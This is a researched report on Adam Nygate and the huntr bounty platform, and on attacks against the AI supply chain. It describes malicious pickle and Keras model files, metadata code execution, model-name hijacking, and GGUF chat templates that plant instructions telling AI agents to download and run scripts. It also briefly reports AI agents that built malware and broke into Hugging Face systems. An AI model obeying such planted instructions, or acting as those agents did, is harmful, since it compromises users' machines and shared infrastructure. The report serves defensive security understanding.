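# Adam Nygate's talks and podcast appearances on AI supply-chain security

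## Who is Adam Nygate, and what is on the public record?

Adam Nygate is a security architect turned product manager who founded huntr, a website that pays outside researchers to find security flaws in open-source software. The site opened in 2020 and covered all kinds of open-source software until August 2023, when a new owner narrowed it to AI software. Since then, Nygate has been associated with the argument that developers build AI systems from poorly secured datasets, models and code, and that the way to find the flaws is to pay a large crowd of researchers.

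Little of that case is on record in Nygate's own words. Most of the written record comes from the two companies that have employed Nygate since 2023, and both have sold products that use huntr's findings.

### The terms

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Its engineers will rarely start from scratch. They may take a public collection of labelled images, download a model that another group has already trained on pictures, adjust it on the hospital's own scans, and run the result with free code that strangers wrote. The images, model and code are part of the AI supply chain, which consists of the datasets, trained models, software libraries and tools that go into an AI system and that its builder may get from others.

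Developers share a trained model as a file containing its pretrained weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who loads the file gets the model's abilities without paying for the training. Developers often get these files from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download trained models.

Each piece of open-source software has a maintainer, who runs the project and decides which changes to accept. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review ... Bug Bounty Reports*, studied maintainers who had used huntr and point out that maintainers have historically lacked a security background and have little or no money to pay people who report flaws. A bug bounty fills that gap with a cash reward for reporting a security flaw under agreed rules. Someone then has to check whether the flaw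 is real and how serious it is, which security staff call triage.

A confirmed flaw can receive an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known security flaws. Each entry, also called a CVE, has a unique number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a notorious flaw in the logging library Log4j. Only organisations designated as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may assign these numbers, and huntr became one.

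### Career

Nygate began as a programmer and moved into security. The Org's *Adam Nygate*, a career profile, lists developer jobs at Gentay and Sageby, followed by posts as solutions architect at Wisenet, senior security architect at the Government Digital Service, which builds the British government's online services, and cyber security lead at BJSS, a technology consultancy. Nygate has a degree in cyber security from Edith Cowan University. With Jake Mimoni and Jamie Slome, Nygate then founded 418sec, which launched huntr in early 2020. Nygate was huntr's chief executive until 2023, when it was bought by Protect AI, a Seattle company that sells security software for AI systems. Nygate joined Protect AI to manage products in threat research, the search for new flaws and methods of attack. According to the staff profile *Adam Nygate*, Nygate is now a principal product manager in threat research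 at Palo Alto Networks, the large cybersecurity company that took over huntr in 2025.

None of Nygate's job titles before 2023 suggests work in machine learning. He came to AI from ordinary open-source security, as someone who builds and runs a platform. Others at Protect AI did the hands-on research into AI flaws.

Accounts differ slightly on who founded 418sec. Nygate, Mimoni and Slome all signed themselves as co-founders in 2020 or soon after, but Protect AI later named Nygate alone as the founder. OpenUK (2022), an organisation that promotes open technology in the United Kingdom, did the same when it put Nygate on its honours list in the open-source software category. The list is modelled on the British state honours, but the award comes from peers in the field. The three probably started the company around an idea of Nygate's, since 418sec introduced Nygate in 2020 as "the brain behind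 the idea".

### Who has owned huntr

Huntr belonged to its founders' company for its first three years. Protect AI announced its purchase of the site on 8 August 2023, as the security industry gathered in Las Vegas for the Black Hat USA conference, and relaunched it as a bug bounty platform only for AI and machine learning. The Org lists Nygate as a Protect AI employee from July, so the companies probably agreed to the sale some weeks before the announcement.

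The announcement contains one of the few statements about AI attributed to Nygate alone. Nygate told Protect AI's readers that "huntr's mission now exclusively centers on discovering and addressing OSS AI/ML vulnerabilities" (OSS means open-source software), and looked forward to a larger reward system for researchers. The statement describes huntr's scope but gives no reason to think AI software is less secure than other software. It also reads like a press release, and communications staff often draft the quotations in press releases.

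Palo Alto Networks acquired huntr in 2025, and its customers now pay in part for what huntr's researchers find. In *Reporting New Threats*, a help page for a licensed product that scans AI models, the company credits "our Huntr community" with driving the data behind its detection. Protect AI had used the findings similarly in its own vulnerability database. An employer with such a product benefits when buyers believe that AI models and tools are full of undiscovered vulnerabilities. That belief may be correct, but the commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence before accepting the companies' account.

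The same caution applies to the figures that accompany Nygate's name in company biographies. Protect AI put huntr's community at more than 10,000 researchers in 2023 and at 15,000 in 2024; Palo Alto Networks now puts it above 16,000. These totals give the size of the network but not how many members have ever filed a valid report. Protect AI also stated that huntr became the fifth-largest CNA in the world in 2022, though its announcement misnamed the role as "Certified Naming Authority". If the ranking is right, huntr handled a great many flaws, but the ranking does not show how serious they were. Nor does it measure skill at finding flaws in AI, because huntr still accepted reports on all open-source software that year.

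Palo Alto Networks says huntr has ranked among the ten largest contributors to the National Vulnerability Database, the United States government's database of CVEs, every year since 2022. It also says huntr works with the open-source AI projects Hugging Face, LlamaIndex and LangChain and coordinates the disclosure of AI flaws with Intel, Nvidia and Microsoft. If those relationships are as close as the company suggests, they are better evidence of standing in the AI field than the 2022 ranking, because they concern AI software directly.

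### Two appearances from before the turn to AI

Four appearances by Nygate can be placed with some confidence. The earliest two have no visible connection with AI.

In *How a startup wants to help secure the open source ecosystem*, a guest article on the open-source blog of the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), Nygate, Mimoni and Slome argued for paying developers to fix security problems in neglected open-source code. The article is undated but was probably written in 2020, since it describes a young site that launched in "early 2020" and was still experimenting with its prices. Its full text survives, making it the best record of how Nygate thought about the problem at the start, although no sentence in it can be attributed to Nygate alone.

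The article also promoted both AWS and 418sec. AWS had given 418sec free credits through a programme for start-ups, and the founders devoted much of the article to the AWS services they had used to build a first version of huntr in two weeks. They closed by inviting organisations to sponsor the site. AWS attached a notice disclaiming responsibility for the content.

Nygate's other early appearance is in episode 7 of *Bug huntr* (2020), a podcast that 418sec made about its own platform, huntr. The episode is 22 minutes long and was released on 2 September 2020. The podcast's guests were hackers, developers and bounty hunters, many of them already part of huntr. Slome was the guest in July 2020, and two other episodes featured "sheriffs", contributors whom huntr paid to review other people's fixes.

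Only a few lines of introduction to bug huntr's *It's about the journey not the destination* survive in writing. According to these, Nygate started programming at a young age by writing hacks for "COD zombies", a mode of the video game Call of Duty, and later worked around the world as a technologist. The introduction also mentions "spoilers" about what was coming next on the site but includes none. The anecdote adds some personal detail to the career profile and fits a familiar path into security work, from breaking games to protecting software. It contains nothing about AI, and no one outside the company was there to challenge Nygate on whether the model worked.

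### The interview at Black Hat, August 2023

Nygate's first known appearance on AI security came almost immediately after the sale of huntr. He was one of four guests whom Protect AI staff interviewed at Black Hat for the MLSecOps (machine learning security operations) Podcast. The others were Daniel Miessler, founder of the company Unsupervised Learning; Adam Shostack, an expert on threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system; and Christina Liaghati of MITRE, an American research organisation that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI. The directory podm8 lists the publication date as 17 August 2023.

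The episode covered three questions: what the overall state of AI and machine learning security is, what the largest threat currently is, and what most needs attention now. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *ML Sec Ops*, Diana Kelley, Protect AI's chief information security officer, discussed all three with Shostack, which suggests that each guest discussed them in a separate conversation.

The description of The MLSecOps Podcast's *Exploring AI/ML Security Risks* (2023) consists of the questions, a link to a video and short biographies of the guests. The written record does not include Nygate's answers, which would be the most direct statement of Nygate's view of AI risk. The description shows that Nygate took part in a discussion of the largest threat to machine learning, but not what Nygate thinks that threat is.

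Protect AI presents the podcast and had announced its purchase of huntr nine days before this episode came out. The podcast's makers introduced Nygate as one of the "expert security leaders" who had sat down with the company's team, though according to The Org's dates, Nygate was already on that team. The interviewer and Nygate were colleagues, speaking at a trade event that their employer sponsored and where it had a stand. Hard questions about huntr were unlikely in that setting, though Nygate may well have spoken candidly.

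The biography in the description also mentions an article by Nominet, the company that runs the .uk internet domain, and appearances on two other podcasts, Zero Hour and Absolute AppSec, without titles or dates. None of the three has been found.

A later episode of the MLSecOps Podcast, *AI Threat Research* (2024), was devoted to huntr, and a long transcript of it exists. It featured Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati, researchers who triaged huntr's reports, and Madison Vorbrich, who managed its community. All three worked for Protect AI. Readers might assume from the topic that Nygate took part, but he was not a guest.

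The host asked Salvati and McInerney which risks should worry organisations most, a question close to the one Nygate was asked at Black Hat. Salvati chose supply-chain attacks, because a company can control its own environment closely and still have no control over what arrives from outside. McInerney was more concerned about the ordinary web interfaces through which users and programs reach a model, and thought attackers were far more likely to break in there than by feeding the model cunning text. The two positions are compatible, since the weak interface may itself be someone else's open-source code, but they differ in emphasis, so neither colleague's answer can safely be taken as Nygate's.

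### The lightning talk at RSA Conference 2024

The appearance most relevant to the supply chain is a short talk from the following spring. Protect AI later put a video of it online with a written summary. *Navigating Vulnerabilities in the AI Supply Chain* is undated but places the talk at "last month's annual RSA Conference", a large security trade event in San Francisco. The year was 2024, because on 2 May 2024 Protect AI (2024) issued a press release announcing its programme for that month's conference, which included a session titled "Vulnerabilities in the AI Supply Chain".

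According to the release, Protect AI had one talk on the conference's official track, which Kelley gave, and free talks at Booth 1655, the company's stand in the exhibition hall. Nygate's was one of the free talks. The release does not include Nygate among its named speakers, but Protect AI's schedule for the stand lists Nygate as "Product Manager", at 12:30 on Wednesday 8 May (misdated "Wednesday May 9th"). The next speaker was due at 1:00, so Nygate had at most half an hour.

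Exhibitors choose the speakers for their own stands, so the talk carries no endorsement from the conference. Protect AI told visitors that the booth talks would show how the company could help them solve their AI security problems, and the written summary reflects that sales purpose. It begins with Nygate's theme, that the datasets, models and software behind AI face risks unlike those of traditional software, and ends with Protect AI's own scanner and vulnerability database. It does not quote Nygate or separate his talk from the advertising. The broad outline is probably his, because the company presents the summary as an introduction to the video, but the wording is best credited to Protect AI.

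Nygate has no known talks, interviews or articles from 2025 or 2026. Palo Alto Networks released a podcast episode on securing the AI supply chain, listed under *Deploy Bravely*, but the guest was Ian Swanson, the former chief executive of Protect AI.

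## Why does Nygate call the AI supply chain a weak point?

Nygate gave his fullest known answer in the RSA Conference talk. No transcript has been found, so this section uses Protect AI's summary, which is in the company's own words.

### The argument

Protect AI divides the AI supply chain into datasets, models and software. Datasets may be proprietary, such as a hospital's patient records, or open, such as collections on Kaggle. They may also consist of data that users supply while using a system, which developers then feed back into it. A company either trains a first-party model from scratch or downloads a third-party model from a hub and perhaps fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for its own task). Software covers a company's own programs, open-source tools, machine learning frameworks, and APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange requests.

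This definition is broad enough to include a hospital's own records, which do not come from a supplier, so it is closer to a list of everything in an AI system that someone might attack.

The company then names five attacks:

- **Prompt injection:** an attacker writes input that makes a model do something its operator did not intend.
- **Prompt extraction:** an attacker gets a model to reveal the operator's hidden instructions.
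- **Weight extraction and model theft:** an attacker steals the weights and so obtains a copy of the model.
- **Data extraction:** an attacker forces a model to reveal sensitive data from its training.
- **Data poisoning:** an attacker tampers with the training data to change how the model behaves.

It also gives four reasons why AI differs from other software. A model is a black box, which makes a malicious change "nearly impossible" to detect and fix. A single model file often contains much intellectual property. AI systems typically have privileged access to very sensitive information. Developers have built many open-source AI tools quickly, without the security that large companies expect.

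Only the first reason is specific to machine learning. Nobody can spot tampering by reading a model's billions of weights the way a programmer can read source code line by line. The other three reasons would apply equally to a customer database or a new payroll system. They explain why AI systems attract attackers, but they don't show that AI needs a different kind of security.

The first reason also seems to conflict with the product that Protect AI advertises on the same page, a scanner for models. The two are compatible if the scanner looks for harmful code in a model's file and the black-box problem concerns behaviour trained into the weights. The summary omits this distinction, though much of the evidence depends on it.

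### Fetching a model by name

Suppose an insurer wants to sort its customers' emails. An engineer finds a suitable fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, loads it with a framework such as PyTorch, and records the experiments in MLflow, an open-source tracking tool. At each step, the insurer has to trust whoever supplied the model or tool.

The engineer's code requests the model from Hugging Face by the publisher's account name and the model's title. The engineer trusts that the account still belongs to the original publisher, but Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that it may not. They published the work through Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, which now employs Nygate. When a publisher deletes its account, Hugging Face releases the account name and anyone can register it. An attacker can then upload a harmful model under the same account name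 and title, and programs that still request the original will fetch the harmful one.

The swap is hardest to notice after one company buys another. If the buyer moves the models to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so nothing breaks and nobody updates the code. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirect stops working and the code downloads the attacker's model instead.

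Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services on which companies run models. On each service they took over a name, uploaded a model containing a hidden program, and deployed it. Both times the program gave them control of the environment running the model, although on Vertex AI that environment had only limited reach. They told Google in February 2025, and it now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names open to takeover. They demonstrated a weakness but did not report any real attack. Developers can largely avoid the weakness by requesting one exact version of a model or keeping a checked copy.

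Attackers can also imitate a known publisher. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that an account named Open-OSS had copied the description of a new OpenAI model word for word. The copy reached Hugging Face's trending list and delivered a program that stole information from Windows computers.

### Loading the file

Next, the framework opens the model file. In Python's pickle format, the file is a list of instructions, though the engineer may think of it as a table of numbers. To turn the file back into objects in memory, which is called deserialization, pickle follows the instructions one at a time. Some of them make Python find a named function and run it.

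Legitimate models use those instructions to rebuild their more complicated parts, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*. The commands run while the model is loading, before it has sorted any email. Programmers have known of the danger since at least 2011, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that such formats make sharing models potentially dangerous.

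Keras, another framework, offers a second route through its Lambda layers, which let a developer put a small piece of custom Python code inside a model. The code can travel with the saved file. Protect AI built its scanner ModelScan to flag these layers because they may run arbitrary code. This kind of weakness is called a model file vulnerability, a flaw in how software stores or loads a model that lets a crafted file do harm. Huntr has since offered bounties for such flaws, and one in Keras is numbered CVE-2025-1550.

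Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove the problem. A safetensors file contains the weights and a block of descriptive text, with no instructions for running functions. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has also blocked functions outside an approved list by default.

That protection can stop popular models from loading. Kellas and colleagues took 1,426 popular repositories (the pages on which publishers store models) that offered only pickle files, and compared the functions each file called with PyTorch's approved list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the stricter loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some software libraries switch the protection off so that their models will load, and their users may not realise it.

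Some models also come with separate Python files, because a new design may need code that the framework lacks. On Hugging Face, the engineer must switch on a setting before this code can run. For *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions about such settings. They found many developers thought the setting only let the framework read descriptive data. None of the five hubs they studied fully isolated the code from the rest of the user's computer.

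### When the file format is safe

In January 2026 Unit 42 showed that loading a model can be unsafe even when its file format is safe. A framework needs a description of the model's structure as well as its weights, and many libraries keep that description in metadata, which is text settings stored with the model. Unit 42 found that NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, a library from researchers at Apple and a Swiss university, would run any function named in the metadata.

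All three passed the settings to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. Their developers meant Hydra to assemble parts of the model and seem to have overlooked that it would accept any function, including one that runs an attacker's code. Loading only safetensors files did not protect Uni2TS and FlexTok, because the fault was in the library that read the settings.

NeMo had contained the flaw since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use its format. Unit 42 alerted the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries now have fixes. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attack using the flaws. Unit 42 has a commercial interest, since it credits a Palo Alto Networks product with the discovery. However, NVIDIA and Salesforce each accepted the finding and issued a CVE rated "High", so the flaws are not in doubt. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred libraries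 that models on Hugging Face rely on, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way, but it did not show that those are vulnerable too.

Attackers have already hidden malware in GGUF files, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that assembles the text a model receives before each reply. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an account that hid a Windows program after the end of the weights, where loading software never reads. The account later altered the templates so that the models would tell users to run a command that unpacked the program.

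When a trigger phrase appeared, a second account's templates inserted an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Safetensors would have blocked the hidden Windows program, because its loader rejects files with extra data, but not the altered templates, because safetensors models also have templates.

### Recording the work in MLflow

The insurer also relies on its MLflow server to hand out only the files it should. When Protect AI announced its purchase of huntr in 2023, its example of a dangerous flaw was a file inclusion vulnerability its researchers had found in MLflow. Such a flaw lets an outsider make a server open files that it should keep private or take in files from elsewhere. Protect AI warned that attackers could gain full access to a company's cloud account, steal its data and expose its models. Reading one file can give an attacker this access because servers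 often store the keys to other systems in files.

This flaw in MLflow came from a mistake by its developers that is common in web software, not from tampering or anything specific to machine learning. The case supports the points about hastily built tools and privileged access, but not the claim that AI has a new kind of weakness.

The same announcement cited figures from Synopsys, a software company, for programs in "Big Data, AI, BI [business intelligence], and ML". Nearly 80% of the code relied on open-source components, and more than 40% of the codebases contained high-risk vulnerabilities. Protect AI gave no figures for other kinds of software, so these don't show that AI software is worse.

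### How different is AI software?

The list of five attacks fits the supply-chain argument poorly. Only data poisoning clearly belongs to the supply chain. Prompt injection, prompt extraction and data extraction usually work by sending input to a model that is already running, although the altered chat templates were a form of prompt injection that arrived inside a downloaded file. Model theft need not involve a company's suppliers. The list also leaves out harmful model files and hijacked names, for which the evidence is much better.

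Two of Nygate's colleagues, the huntr triagers Salvati and McInerney, challenged his view more directly in their episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, a couple of months before the RSA talk. Salvati said there was "almost no difference" between hunting for flaws in AI tools and in other software, and that 99% of what was on huntr was ordinary network services and web applications. McInerney worried more about web interfaces than about attacks through the model, and said that API security was essentially AI security "at this point".

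This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, in which Protect AI complained of a "critical lack" of the AI skills needed to find these threats. Each statement suited its occasion, since the announcement promoted a specialist platform and the podcast encouraged newcomers to join it.

Salvati's 99% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because huntr offered no bounties at the time for flaws in models themselves, and McInerney advised beginners to start with tools that had web components. The figure therefore reflects which flaws huntr asked for as well as which flaws existed. McInerney's low estimate of attacks through the model is also out of date, because people now let AI agents run commands. The template that Düzgün found was written to exploit that permission.

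Nygate could accept most of what the triagers said and still defend a version of the argument. The triagers described AI tools as "very different" from regular web applications in one respect. An AI tool has to accept large amounts of data, often from remote users, while an ordinary website may take in a profile picture and store it somewhere safe. McInerney told researchers to look first at how these tools handle files. He also said that many machine learning engineers had trained in statistics and never worked in general software development, and that some useful tools began as side projects with no professional security testing.

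Hyrum Anderson, a specialist in machine learning security, takes a similar position. According to the description of Anderson's talk *Securing Machine Learning*, the AI supply chain inherits the vulnerabilities of the software supply chain and adds further risks. On this view, most of the flaws are familiar, but AI tools give attackers more chances to reach them. This view is easier to defend than Protect AI's description of the AI supply chain as "a whole new beast", and it fits the evidence from MLflow and the three libraries well.

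### How common are malicious models?

A supply chain can be weak without being under heavy attack, so it matters whether a study counts models that could do harm or models built to do it. The largest published number, in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, mixes the two and comes from the company's scans of files for Hugging Face. Independent researchers have since made narrower counts. In *DITTO*, for example, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pickle files in popular new repositories and inspected some of them by hand.

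| Source | What they examined on Hugging Face | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models |
| Siddiq and colleagues, January 2026 | 2.1 million repositories | 36,697 (1.74%) with custom code that can run at loading; no clear evidence of malware |
| Qin and colleagues, October 2026 | 10,023 popular repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 | 929 (9.3%) using pickle; 21 files that Hugging Face labelled "unsafe", all harmless |
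| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories, searched for malicious GGUF files | 5 malicious models with 2,428 downloads |

Protect AI's total shows how often its scanner raised a concern, but it is weak evidence of how many models were malicious. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it managed to scan. Protect AI's ModelScan raised fewer false alarms overall, but it too flagged all 21 of the harmless files labelled "unsafe" and could not scan about 30% of the test files.

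Scanners also miss things, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a model is safe. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven files that other researchers had packaged to evade inspection, and none of the three could scan any of the files.

Pickle seems to be declining among new models. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories, while Qin and colleagues later found them in 9.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study included older repositories and identified formats only by file extension, but the gap is large enough to suggest that publishers are moving to safer formats. Old files will remain a risk for some time, since repositories containing pickle models had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month in the earlier study.

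Düzgün's count is the best recent evidence of actual attacks, though it covers only one format. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious. Hugging Face has since disabled the malicious ones. The number of victims is unknown, because one person may download a file several times and a download does not mean the hidden program ran.

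Automation may make such attacks more common. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published models designed to steal passwords and keys. The security company JFrog uncovered the case in November 2026. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Counts of malicious uploads also leave out the risk of someone breaking into the hub itself. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. An intruder who altered popular models there could reach far more people than the five malicious uploads did.

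## How is paying outside researchers meant to make it safer?

The reasoning behind huntr predates its focus on AI. In their article for AWS, Nygate and colleagues started from the familiar open-source idea that if enough developers read a program's code, someone will notice its security flaws before they harm the organisations that use it. The founders accepted this "many eyes" argument but thought developers concentrated on a small set of projects and on those that companies sponsor directly, leaving most open-source code with less scrutiny. They argued that a cash reward could draw developers to the rest.

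They also found fault with three existing ways of tackling the problem:

- On feature-request platforms, companies pay developers to add functions to a project. The founders did not spell out their objection, but it is presumably that new features do nothing for security.
- Scanning tools, which they called open-source "antivirus", look for known flaws but don't always offer a repair.
- Sponsorship programmes pay a project every month without requiring any particular work, so sponsors can only hope for help when they need it.

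The complaint about sponsorship is the most debatable, because a maintainer with a steady income may prevent flaws that a bounty would only pay someone to find later. The founders offered no evidence on which approach makes code safer for the same money.

### From paying for fixes to paying for findings

In huntr's first design, organisations told 418sec which open-source programs they depended on, and 418sec offered bounties for fixing known flaws in those programs. A developer downloaded the code, wrote a fix and received $25 once 418sec approved it. The founders reported that more than 60% of issues had a fix, but did not say how many issues there were.

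According to Huntr's early instructions on GitHub, developers submitted fixes to 418sec's copy of a project, to spare the original project's maintainer long discussions. A fix made users safer only once the original project adopted it. The founders wrote that projects were adopting fixes, but didn't say how many.

Under the same instructions, reporting a flaw and fixing it were separate tasks. Anyone could report a flaw. After some automatic checks, the report appeared on huntr's public site so that others could fix the flaw, but attackers could read it too. Huntr later made new reports private.

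Finding a flaw eventually paid more than fixing it. Under Huntr's *Terms of Service*, in force in 2024, a researcher earned a bounty for each validated report, and whoever wrote the fix usually earned an extra 25% of that amount. This fits poorly with the founders' complaint that scanners find problems without solving them, although maintainers could now collect the payment for fixes themselves.

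### The turn to AI

When Protect AI bought huntr in 2023, the site dropped projects unrelated to AI. Huntr told its users that others were already widely working to secure the software supply chain but had overlooked AI, and that a narrower scope would leave more money for each bounty. It acknowledged the change from its original vision. In his statement on the sale, Nygate said the new scope would promote "trust, data security, and responsible AI/ML deployment", but he did not explain what should happen to the neglected projects huntr was leaving behind.

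Protect AI offered $50,000 in the first contest, which covered Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running and training models. Transformers is popular and backed by a company, so it is hardly the kind of project the founders worried about in 2020. The best defence of the choice is that an AI library can have millions of downloads and still get little attention from people trained to attack it.

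Huntr also said it might multiply a bounty by up to ten if the flaw let an attacker read or alter a model or its training data. It later added a separate programme for flaws in model files. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offered up to $1,500 for pickle files and up to $3,000 for other formats. The limit was probably lower for pickle because its dangers were already well known. Staff set each amount case by case and could not promise a CVE or a date for public disclosure.

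Huntr still paid up to $3,000 for model file reports in June 2026, when its *Select your report type* listed up to $1,500 for flaws in open-source repositories. It stopped accepting repository reports at the end of that month. In August 2026, only the model file programme was still open for ordinary reports.

### What happened to a report

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* set out the procedure for open-source AI software as it stood in 2025:

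1. The researcher filled in a form and included a working demonstration of the attack. Only the researcher, the maintainers whom huntr contacted and the site's administrators could see the report.
2. Huntr invited the maintainer to confirm or reject the flaw. If the maintainer did not respond, huntr's own staff ruled on it within 45 days.
3. If the flaw was valid, the researcher earned a bounty and huntr assigned a CVE where one applied. Huntr generally respected a maintainer's wish not to have a CVE, but could overrule it when a flaw put a large number of users at significant risk.
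4. The maintainer wrote a fix, or reviewed one from the researcher, and told huntr which change to the code contained it. Huntr then paid whoever had written it.
5. Huntr published the report 90 days after its submission unless the maintainer made a reasonable request for more time.

Huntr normally paid on the 25th of the month, though its terms allowed up to two months after validation.

Researchers earned payment for valid flaws, whether or not anyone fixed them. If a maintainer never replied, huntr could still confirm the flaw and publish it without a fix. Publishing on a deadline puts pressure on maintainers and lets users protect themselves, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw.

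Huntr's staff usually rejected reports about test code, live websites and outdated components, and gave little weight to flaws that an attacker could not exploit remotely. A server that let strangers upload pickle files normally qualified, but a library that only loaded them on the user's own computer did not. Huntr asked researchers to consider whether anyone was likely to exploit the flaw and whether it affected a significant share of the project's users. That test spares maintainers trivial reports, but it also steers researchers back towards widely used software.

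### The Keras case

CVE-2025-1550, the Keras flaw mentioned earlier, shows how hard it can be to tell what a bounty achieved. A Keras model is a compressed bundle containing the weights and a description of the model's structure. When Keras loads the bundle, it rebuilds the model from the description. Akçam explains in *Inside CVE-2025-1550* that the description could name functions from outside Keras and specify their inputs. A crafted model could therefore run an attacker's commands as it loaded, even with Keras's "safe mode" on.

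Mevlüt Akçam chose Keras as a suitable target while studying huntr's model file programme, so the prospect of a bounty led another researcher to examine it. In its introduction to Akçam's account, huntr says the discovery came before Google "even filed" the CVE.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), names Gabriele Digregorio as the reporter, not Akçam. Google, not huntr, assigned the number, reserving it on 21 February 2025 and publishing the entry on 11 March with a severity of 7.3 out of 10. Both accounts can be true if Akçam and Digregorio found the flaw independently. Akçam does not mention a payment or say whether huntr passed the finding to Google, so the case is weak evidence that huntr's bounty led to the fix. It is better evidence that more than one person can find a serious flaw, which is a good reason to fix it quickly.

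The repair, in version 3.8.0, restricted the loader to functions from Keras's own family of packages, but this was not enough. *Keras untrusted model arbitrary file write* (2025), from the security company JFrog, describes how an attacker could misuse a Keras function for downloading files to overwrite files on the victim's computer. JFrog published this second flaw, CVE-2025-8747, in August 2025, and it affected versions up to 3.11.0. This time, a salaried JFrog researcher found the flaw.

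### What a bounty is worth

A rough estimate of the pay helps explain who hunts for these flaws. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours on a model format and has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of earning the full $3,000. The expected reward is $600, or $20 an hour. For an open-source flaw, which pays at most $1,500, the same effort and odds would bring $10 an hour. Both estimates are generous because they use the top payment.

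An experienced security consultant in London or San Francisco would be unlikely to do this for the money. It makes more sense for students, for people in countries with lower wages, and for anyone who wants practice or a public reputation. The hunters Huntr has profiled fit that description reasonably well. They include a security engineer in Vietnam, a PhD candidate and someone who competes in hacking competitions. But Huntr chose them for publicity, so they may not be typical.

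The overall payments also suggest that few members earn much. Protect AI's *The First AI/ML Supply Chain Vulnerability Database* reports total earnings of over $500,000 among more than 15,000 researchers and maintainers, or about $33 each on average. A small number of active members probably earned most of it.

Researchers can expect to earn more per hour by reusing a trick that works in several places. If trying it on a second format takes five hours at the same odds, the expected reward rises to $120 an hour. Huntr encouraged this approach with a guide to a common flaw in the way programs unpack archives, since many model formats are archives under another name. Reusing a trick can quickly clear out a whole class of mistakes, but it gives researchers less reason to spend weeks on an unfamiliar flaw that may come to nothing, or on a poisoned dataset whose effects are hard to demonstrate.

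Paying for findings can also produce disagreements about what counts as a flaw. Huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive* publicised a researcher's method of hiding commands in a llamafile, a format that packs a language model into a runnable program. Anyone who runs a stranger's program already risks running hidden commands, and the format's lead developer did not consider the method a vulnerability. Huntr conceded that it was not one "per-se".

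### How the findings became products

Huntr's owners have recovered some of the cost by selling what the researchers find. SecurityWeek's *Eight Vulnerabilities Disclosed in the AI Development Supply Chain* describes two ways Protect AI detects flaws, scanning and bounty hunters. In January 2024, Protect AI introduced Guardian, a gateway that uses the company's scanner to keep unsafe models out of a customer's systems. New attack techniques reported to huntr would be natural additions to the scanner's rules, although SecurityWeek does not trace any particular rule to a bounty.

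Protect AI launched Sightline, a vulnerability database, in May 2024. The company said the core of the database was flaws found by huntr's community, which was finding more than 50 a month. Anyone could read the public entries and their repair advice for free. Paying customers also saw flaws an average of about 30 days before huntr disclosed them, and could get the patches and advice for them. At one point Sightline listed 56 flaws that were not yet public.

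Protect AI advertised that the early warnings covered flaws that already had a fix. During that month, everyone else could install the fix but had no particular reason to hurry. Anyone can usually read the code of an open-source fix, so a capable attacker might work out the flaw from it before ordinary users learned that the fix was important. A small hospital without a subscription would be more exposed than a bank with one, even if both ran the same tool.

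A reasonable case for the arrangement is that subscriptions can help pay for bounties, without which some of the flaws might have stayed hidden from everyone except attackers. But a longer gap between the fix and its publication makes an early-warning service more valuable, so its owner has a financial reason not to shorten the gap. Nothing on record shows that Protect AI delayed a disclosure for that reason.

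Palo Alto Networks' licensed model scanner is part of a product called Prisma AIRS, but the company also publishes its verdicts on Hugging Face's public models in a database where anyone, including non-customers, can look up a model and dispute the result.

The company has also taken more control of the findings. Under the 2024 terms, researchers gave huntr exclusive rights to their reports but could discuss a flaw once huntr or the project had made it public. Huntr's *Participation Terms* for the new programme let Palo Alto Networks sell the findings and build them into products, and forbid contributors to disclose them to any third party. Contributors may still use their own work for non-commercial research and teaching. Prizes are now discretionary, whereas the 2024 terms guaranteed the money allocated to each validated report.

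### From bounties to contests

In June 2026, huntr largely gave up the model that Nygate founded it on. *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, signed by "The Huntr Team", announced timed contests in which people try to trick AI agents that huntr runs in a closed test environment. The team attributed the change to slow triage, duplicate reports, disputes over severity and too much paperwork. In a contest, software immediately checks whether an attack has worked.

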